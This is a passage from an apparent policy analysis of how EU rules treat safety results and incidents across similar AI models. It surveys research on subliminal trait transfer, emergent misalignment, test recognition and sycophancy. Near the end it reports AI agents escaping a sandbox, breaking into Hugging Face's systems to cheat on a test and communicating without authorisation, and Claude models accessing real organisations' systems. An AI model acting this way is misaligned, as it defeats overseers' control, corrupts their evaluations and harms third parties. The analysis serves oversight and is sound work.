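Ancestry could matter more for propensities. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up another's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for some animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on them, and the student often came to favour the same animal. Misalignment could pass between models in a similar way. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had started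 from different random weights, so it seemed limited to closely related models.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) worked out which part of the relationship matters. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million weights, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a transfer whenever a student favoured the animal more than every control student did. The control students had learned from numbers written by a model without the preference.

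| What teacher and student shared | Runs with a transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Models that share only their data resemble the earlier hard case in which a provider repeats a pre-training run with new random starting weights. Here such a repeat was a poor substitute for the original, which fits the EU's treatment of it as a distinct model. The gap was smaller in OLMo, a family of larger models, where transfers occurred in 86% of runs within the same model and 48% of runs between models that shared only their training data.

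Developers can also distill a model by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for close relatives with this method. In 13 of the 30 pairs of different models they tried, the student picked up more of the preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues still found it in Pythia-160M. The two teams used different models and settings, so both may be right.

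Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could depend on the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same instructions as in training, but in 13% when it had none. The rate before training was 9%. A safety test could likewise miss an inherited trait if its instructions differed from those in the finished product.

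*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why traits transfer less well between different models. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model. Shared weights are therefore relevant to a model's propensities. But a small model's preference for wolves is very different from dangerous behaviour, and although the experiments show how traits spread, they don't measure how often related models pass the same safety tests.

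### One starting point, different results

Choi and colleagues came closer to measuring the spread within a lineage by training the same checkpoint repeatedly. As an earlier section described, one set-up with a high average failed in about one run in five. Their other results show that one model's reliability poorly predicts another's. They trained four related models, drawing 500 examples for each run from a larger pool. BERT-base never fell below the required accuracy in 59 runs, but BERT-large fell below it 11 times, RoBERTa-large 13 times and RoBERTa-base 46 times.

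Developers of fine-tuned models rarely document this variation. Choi and colleagues checked the model cards of 300 such models and found no training failure rates, and only three cards with results from more than one run. Failure here means that the model did not learn its task, which concerns capabilities. A run that succeeded by this measure could still have changed the model's propensities.

Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B make a useful comparison for safeguards. Meta lists the first as the base model of the second, so the two share a pre-training run. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives results for both on AgentHarm, which asks a model with software tools to carry out 44 harmful tasks. The safety score is one minus the average share of each task that the model completed.

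| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Resistance to instructions planted in data | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| AgentHarm safety | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Llama 3.3 and the older model share ancestry, have similar general scores and were similarly resistant to planted instructions. Yet Llama 3.3 completed almost three times as much of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm. Some of the difference may reflect skill, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe. Each model was also tested only once. Even so, a developer that had applied the older model's result to Llama 3.3 would have greatly underestimated how much of the harmful tasks it completed.

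### Narrow training, broad misalignment

The one-third compute threshold for outside modifiers rests on the assumption that small changes have small effects. Betley and colleagues challenged this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they selected, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions they fixed in advance.

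*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The two versions used about the same compute, so the amount of training can't explain the effect, and no compute threshold could distinguish them.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, later reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it inconsistent across 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on flawed code and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned both times. Llama 3.1 70B became misaligned in one run but not clearly in the other, although only the random seed had changed. When they used reckless medical advice instead of flawed code, all 12 models became misaligned.

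Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the broadest comparison, with eight models and 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons, and left out any question on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

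A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. Averaged over the training sets and behaviours, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, even though both had the same training procedure. The method may have reached less of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture. Copies that learned good answers to the same prompts barely shifted.

Capability tests would have missed most of these changes. In six of the eight models, the average score across science questions, school mathematics and following instructions changed by at most 1.7 points. The average refusal rate changed by at most 6.3 points in every model. A single overall safety score can also miss a large change, since Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.08 but a shift of 0.43 in deception.

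The eight questions from the original study tracked the overall amount of misalignment fairly well. But Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, and in 68% of the pairs the models differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behaviour. A developer that screens updates with a short questionnaire would treat many of these pairs as alike.

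The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. This may be because the first result comes mostly from flawed code, while the second averages over many kinds of data. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, which is a serious limitation given how much the random seed mattered for Llama 3.1.

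Fine-tuning may have such large effects because it strengthens something the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

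If that is right, the original model contains some information about what fine-tuning could bring out. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could partly predict its alignment scores afterwards. This helps an original provider foresee what outsiders might do to its model, but it requires a special study of the weights, because an ordinary clean test result doesn't contain this information.

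### How little compute these changes take

Schreiber and Goldstein trained on 5,400 examples. Suppose each was 500 units of text long and the original model had learned from 15 trillion units. By the earlier ratio of new text to original text, the modification used

5,400 × 500 / (15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-7

of the original compute, or about 0.00002%. A modifier could repeat it nearly two million times before reaching the one-third threshold. The assumed lengths are guesses, but an error of a factor of ten in either of them would hardly matter.

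The amount of training mattered even within such a small modification. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment appeared only after step 8 of about 40, when the model had been trained on roughly 1,000 examples and had already learned at least 93% of the task. Stopping early preserved most of the skill without the misalignment, but the stopping point was far below any training threshold that regulators have proposed. Early stopping also failed to separate the skill from the misalignment when the training data were reckless medical advice.

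A small modification can raise capabilities as well. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 27% to 57%, partly because they also made the model think for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. At the chips' full speed of about 10^15 operations a second, that is

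16 × 26 × 60 × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

The original model has about 32.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification used less than 0.001% of that.

The training probably drew out mathematical ability that the base model already had. A tester who had tried hard enough to elicit that ability might have predicted the gain. An earlier result therefore covers small modifications better when it includes such attempts, and would not cover them if the testers had only asked the original model ordinary questions.

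### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An update can also change a model's behaviour in ways its provider did not expect. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model flattered users excessively. It reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. According to its account the following month, the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company gave the good scores and users' reactions more weight than the testers' unease.

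OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that the changes together had probably weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The updated model had the same name and good scores, so every class in this section would have included both it and its predecessor. Inheriting the old results would have been a mistake, but rerunning the same tests was no better, because none of them covered the property that changed. The testers' impressions were the best evidence available, which is a reason to give people some unstructured time with every update, even one that passes the usual tests.

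### What general scores predict

A model's benchmark scores are a good guide to its scores on similar benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension ranked the models in much the same order.

Scores on safety tests didn't correlate in this way. Benchmarks meant to measure refusal, for example, often correlated weakly or negatively. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A test's format often affected the ranking of models more than its subject did. Tests that use another AI model to grade free answers produced similar rankings, even when they covered different subjects.

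Some safety tests may actually measure capability. BBQ, for example, is meant to detect social bias. A model might read only that Maria and John go to the gym, then be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model can get this wrong through prejudice or bad reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. The Code calls for developers to compare models on "relevant" benchmarks, and a benchmark's name clearly isn't enough to establish its relevance.

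A model with no skill can also score well on a benchmark. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other AI systems, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also compared general knowledge with behaviour in realistic settings. They combined scores on two knowledge tests and checked how well these predicted three other results:

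| Result | Correlation with knowledge, 20 or 21 models | Correlation in a larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer-service tasks | +0.60 | Not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | +0.08 | +0.34 (41 models) |

Even a correlation of +0.60 gives only modest support for treating a stronger model's results as an upper limit on a weaker model's. If the scores follow a normal distribution and two models are chosen at random, the one that scores higher on knowledge will also do better at the tasks about 71% of the time. That percentage is higher for pairs with a large gap in knowledge, but a developer usually wants to compare two models that are close.

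The effect on the earlier retest calculation is small too. A correlation of r multiplies the standard deviation of the unknown score by √(1 − r²), which is 0.8 when r is 0.6. An uncertainty of 10 points would fall to 8, still well above the break-even value of 4.9. The correlation would have to be about 0.87 to make a retest unnecessary in that example.

General scores are almost useless for predicting propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' user-rated general quality and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. Choosing the higher-quality of two models would identify the safer one only about 53% of the time.

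The developer was more informative. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, differences between companies accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on resistance to tricks. This is plausible because companies train their models differently, though the study included only a few models from each. The result suggests that a developer's other recent models are a better reference class for behaviour than a rival's model with the same scores.

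A model's dangerous knowledge is also an uncertain guide to its safeguards. *FUSE* (2026) ranked 12 models by their dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, by how well they withstood harmful requests, and by how severe their harmful answers were. The correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but 12 models are too few to settle whether the rankings are related. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests in seven models, and it disappeared when they had 18 models.

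None of these studies checks whether general scores predict the results of a developer's full dangerous capability tests. Google relied on that inference for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the evidence for it is indirect.

### Models that recognise a test

Comparing two models' test results assumes that the test works equally well on both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models are increasingly likely to recognise certain tasks as tests and to behave differently during them than in real use. If a newer model does this more often than its predecessor, it will look safer than it is.

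Suppose the older model misbehaves in 10% of real situations and the newer one in 15%. The older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 60%, and both behave perfectly whenever they do. The observed rates are then

older model: 10% × 0.8 = 8%

newer model: 15% × 0.4 = 6%.

The newer model passes the comparison even though it misbehaves 50% more often than the older one. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error isn't due to chance.

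Test recognition matters most when measuring propensities and refusals. A model could also hide a capability by failing on purpose, but a chemistry quiz gives it less reason to act differently than a staged opportunity for blackmail. Even a fresh test of a new model can mislead in this way, so developers that compare versions should also estimate how often each one recognises the test.

### Class against property

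In this table, "for" means that members of the class tend to resemble each other in the property, and "against" means that they often don't. "Strong" and "weak" describe the quality of the evidence.

| Class | Capabilities | Propensities | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pre-training run | Weak, for: relatives share more errors, but so do accurate models that aren't related. Missing for dangerous capabilities at the frontier | Weak, mixed: traits can pass easily between relatives, but fine-tuning from one base can change behaviour broadly | Weak, against: Llama 3.3 carried out far more harmful tasks than Llama 3.1. Missing for separate filters |
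| Modification with little compute | Weak, mixed: narrow fine-tuning mostly left general scores alone, but 1,000 worked solutions doubled a mathematics score | Strong, against: several teams caused broad misalignment with a tiny share of the original compute | Weak, mixed: average refusal rates moved little, though harmful answers increased. Missing for separate filters |
| Similar general benchmark scores | Strong, for, in knowledge and reasoning. Weak, for, in work with tools. Missing for full dangerous capability tests | Strong, against: correlations are small or change from one group of models to another | Weak, against: knowledge hardly predicts resistance to tricks, but the samples are small |

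## Whether incidents pass between similar models as readily as clean results

A developer that applies an earlier model's clean result to a new model is claiming that the two are alike in whatever the test measured. If they are, a failure should carry over too. For example, if Gemini 3.1 Pro had caused a serious incident in the spring, Google could hardly have relied on that model's February tests for 3.6 Flash while treating the incident as irrelevant.

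This symmetry argument has three premises:

1. Models A and B are alike in some property, such as how they behave when they can't complete a task honestly.
2. Their likeness doesn't depend on whether A's result was good or bad.
3. A's result reflects that property, and not a peculiarity of A's test or set-up.

It follows that anyone who accepts A's pass as evidence about B should also accept A's failure.

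The third premise can easily fail. A badly secured test environment may have caused an incident, and a test that was too easy may have produced a pass. Developers have a reason to look for such explanations after an incident but not after a pass, so a fair rule would require the same scrutiny of both.

The first premise needs care when applied to capabilities, because developers often claim only that the new model is no stronger than the old one. On that claim, passes on capability tests carry over from stronger models to weaker ones, but failures carry over only from weaker models to stronger ones, because a weaker model may lack a dangerous ability that a stronger one has. Propensities and safeguards can't be ranked this way, so the argument applies to them in both directions.

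### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Even when a failure and a pass both carry over to a similar model, they needn't have equal weight, because a single failure shows that a hazard exists, but a single passed test doesn't rule one out.

Suppose 3% of models have some dangerous flaw, and a test finds the flaw half the time and never gives a false alarm. If A fails, it certainly has the flaw. If A passes, the chance that it has the flaw falls only from 3% to

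(0.03 × 0.5) / (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97) ≈ 1.5%.

Let s be the chance that B shares A's condition, flawed or not, because of what the two models have in common. Otherwise B has the usual 3% chance. Then

P(B has the flaw) = s × P(A has the flaw) + (1 − s) × 3%.

| Link between A and B | Chance that B has the flaw if A passed | Chance that B has the flaw if A failed |
|---|---|---|
| Close (s = 80%) | 1.8% | 81% |
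| Distant (s = 20%) | 2.7% | 22% |
| None (s = 0) | 3% | 3% |

Under the 2% standard from the earlier retest example, a close relative can inherit A's pass, but a distant one needs its own test. If A fails, however, the flaw is about seven times as likely even in the distant relative. A failure in one model can therefore be a good reason to review another, even when the two are too different to share a pass. This matters most for propensities and safeguards, because ancestry and benchmark scores often predict these poorly.

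The imbalance depends on the flaw being rare. If a certain trick works on nearly every model, one more failure is no surprise, and a pass on a thorough test is more informative. False alarms would also make a failure weaker evidence.

### How the Code treats bad news

The Code of Practice lets incidents carry over between models more easily than clean results. Its glossary, by Samwald and colleagues, defines a *similar model* as any general-purpose model that the developer assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. The developer doesn't need benchmark scores or access to the weights, and the model doesn't have to be on the market. A rival's closed model or an unreleased prototype could therefore count as similar, although neither would be likely to qualify as a safe reference model.

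The Code adopts the symmetry argument in this respect, because the definition also expressly includes safe reference models and similarly safe or safer models. A developer that uses model A to exempt model B from some duties therefore can't later claim that an incident with A is irrelevant to B.

Incidents in similar models matter at three points:

- **Identifying risks.** Under Measure 2.1, developers take account of serious incidents and near misses in similar models when they list the risks a model might pose. A near miss is a situation that could have led to a serious incident but didn't.
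- **Reviewing the framework.** Under Measure 1.3, developers review their safety framework at least every 12 months. They must do so sooner if, for example, an incident or near miss in a similar model is likely to indicate that one of their own models poses an unacceptable risk.
- **Updating the model report.** Measure 7.6 lists incidents and near misses in similar models among the possible reasons to update a model's report, which also requires a full assessment.

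So a near miss in a similar model can be enough to require a new assessment, while a similar model's clean record exempts a developer from duties only if the exemption's stricter conditions are also met. The calculation above supports treating the two differently.

One weakness is that the definition of a similar model requires similarity in all three respects. A developer could argue that a model with different tools has different affordances, so its incidents don't count. That argument would make sense if the tools caused the incident, but not if the cause was a tendency both models share.

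News of an incident also has to reach other developers. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, but not to each other. They don't have to report near misses separately. Some incidents may not even reach the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes an incident known as RubyGems that OpenAI had not formally reported, and notes that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

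### Six months to replace a reference model

A safe reference model can lose its status because of a serious incident. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference for the dependent model or carry out the duties it skipped.

Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases. Suppose a model had qualified by comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol had lost its status on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed Sol's part in an intrusion into Hugging Face. The dependent model's deadline would be 21 January 2027. By 17 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2. At that pace, a developer could replace and withdraw the dependent model before the deadline without getting the external evaluation it had skipped.

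The skipped external evaluation should take only about eight weeks, by the Code's figures. A developer with many dependent models might need longer, but the Code could set a shorter limit and allow such developers extensions.

Measure 7.6 partly fills the gap. Because the reference model counts as a similar model, an incident involving it can require a new assessment of the dependent model within "a reasonable amount of time". However, the developer might do that assessment without external evaluators while the exemption lasts.

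The clause also leaves the developer to judge when the reference has lost its status, so a slow internal investigation could delay the start of the six-month period.

If model B qualified for the exemption because it resembled model A, then A's failure is still evidence about B after the developer starts comparing B with model C instead. The exemption's third condition should prevent a careless switch, because B doesn't qualify if there are reasonable grounds to think it is materially riskier than C. A clearer rule would require the developer to explain why B doesn't share A's fault.

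### Who decides which models are alike

A developer benefits from a broad reference class when it cites passed safety evaluations and from a narrow one after an incident. Suppose it cites ten related models as evidence of safety but treats any model that causes an incident as a special case. The remaining models will then always have a perfect record, whatever the true rate of incidents.

There is still a good case for letting developers choose. They know how they trained each model and can investigate what caused a failure. A regulator that applied a fixed rule, such as treating all models with the same family name as similar, would include some models without the fault and miss others that have it. The AI Office also has too few staff to trace the history of every model.

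The checks on this choice are uneven. Developers must justify their use of the exemption in writing. The Code doesn't require a similar justification when they decide that a model is *not* similar to one that caused an incident, though they must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. External evaluators could challenge a doubtful comparison, but developers who use the exemption don't have to involve them.

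The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access alone isn't enough, because the Code lets developers decide what information is relevant and present judgement calls as technical necessities. She proposes a public list, owned by the regulator, of the points where developers make these judgements. Developers would have to disclose each decision and the principles behind it, so that the Office could compare companies. The choice of a reference class would fit well on this list.

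Measure 7.2 offers another remedy that needs no change to the Code. In each model report, developers must list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would fail. A developer that relies on A's results could list a serious incident with A as one of those conditions. Doing so would commit it to the class before it knew whether news about A would be good or bad.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on a model, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These channels could matter a great deal when only a developer's staff know that two models share a fault.

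### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when some of them escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, trying to cheat on the test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

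A few days earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had presented Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as one family, and OpenAI treated all three as "High" in cybersecurity. After the incident, OpenAI initially emphasized a much narrower class. On 28 July, it said that no models planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, and that it had never intended to release the research model (OpenAI, 2026). Both statements could be true, but they are little evidence of whether other models had the same tendencies.

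METR had already found that Sol, the released model, tried to cheat more often than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*. This was a reason to closely watch a more capable research model from the same company.

In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explained further that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The most relevant reference class may therefore be the models that share this training, whatever their names or benchmark scores. Only OpenAI knows which models those are. The independent investigation did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour arose in training.

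OpenAI applied the lesson to later models. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, expanded its alignment training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring rule for models at least as capable as Sol to cover evaluations as well as training.

It is less clear whether OpenAI applied the lesson to the models already on sale. It had promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework, but it didn't mention a revised risk assessment of Sol, Terra or Luna in its August account. It may have sent one to the AI Office without publishing it, since developers don't have to publish their model reports in full.

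Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, there was a strong case for revising Sol's assessment. Sol had taken part itself, so OpenAI wouldn't have needed to decide whether the research model was similar to it. The case is weaker for Terra and Luna because they may lack the skill for such an attack, but they could still share the tendency to cheat.

OpenAI's best counterargument is that the test left out protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is a good reason not to assume that the public version of Sol would behave as it did in the test. But it also means that Sol's safety depends heavily on those protections, so a revised assessment should test how reliably they work.

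The research model's status also raises a legal problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the reporting duties in Article 55 apply only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. If an unreleased model had acted alone, its developer might not have had to report the incident, even though it could be strong evidence about a similar model on sale.

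Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing its own past cybersecurity evaluations, and urged other companies to do the same. It checked more than 140,000 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. If every run had carried the same risk, a sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 98% chance of containing no incidents.

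Anthropic could not have known whether Claude and OpenAI's unreleased model were similar in the Code's sense, but the two companies had run similar kinds of tests, which was enough reason for Anthropic to investigate. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic also halted cybersecurity evaluations with internet access while it reviewed its testing infrastructure.
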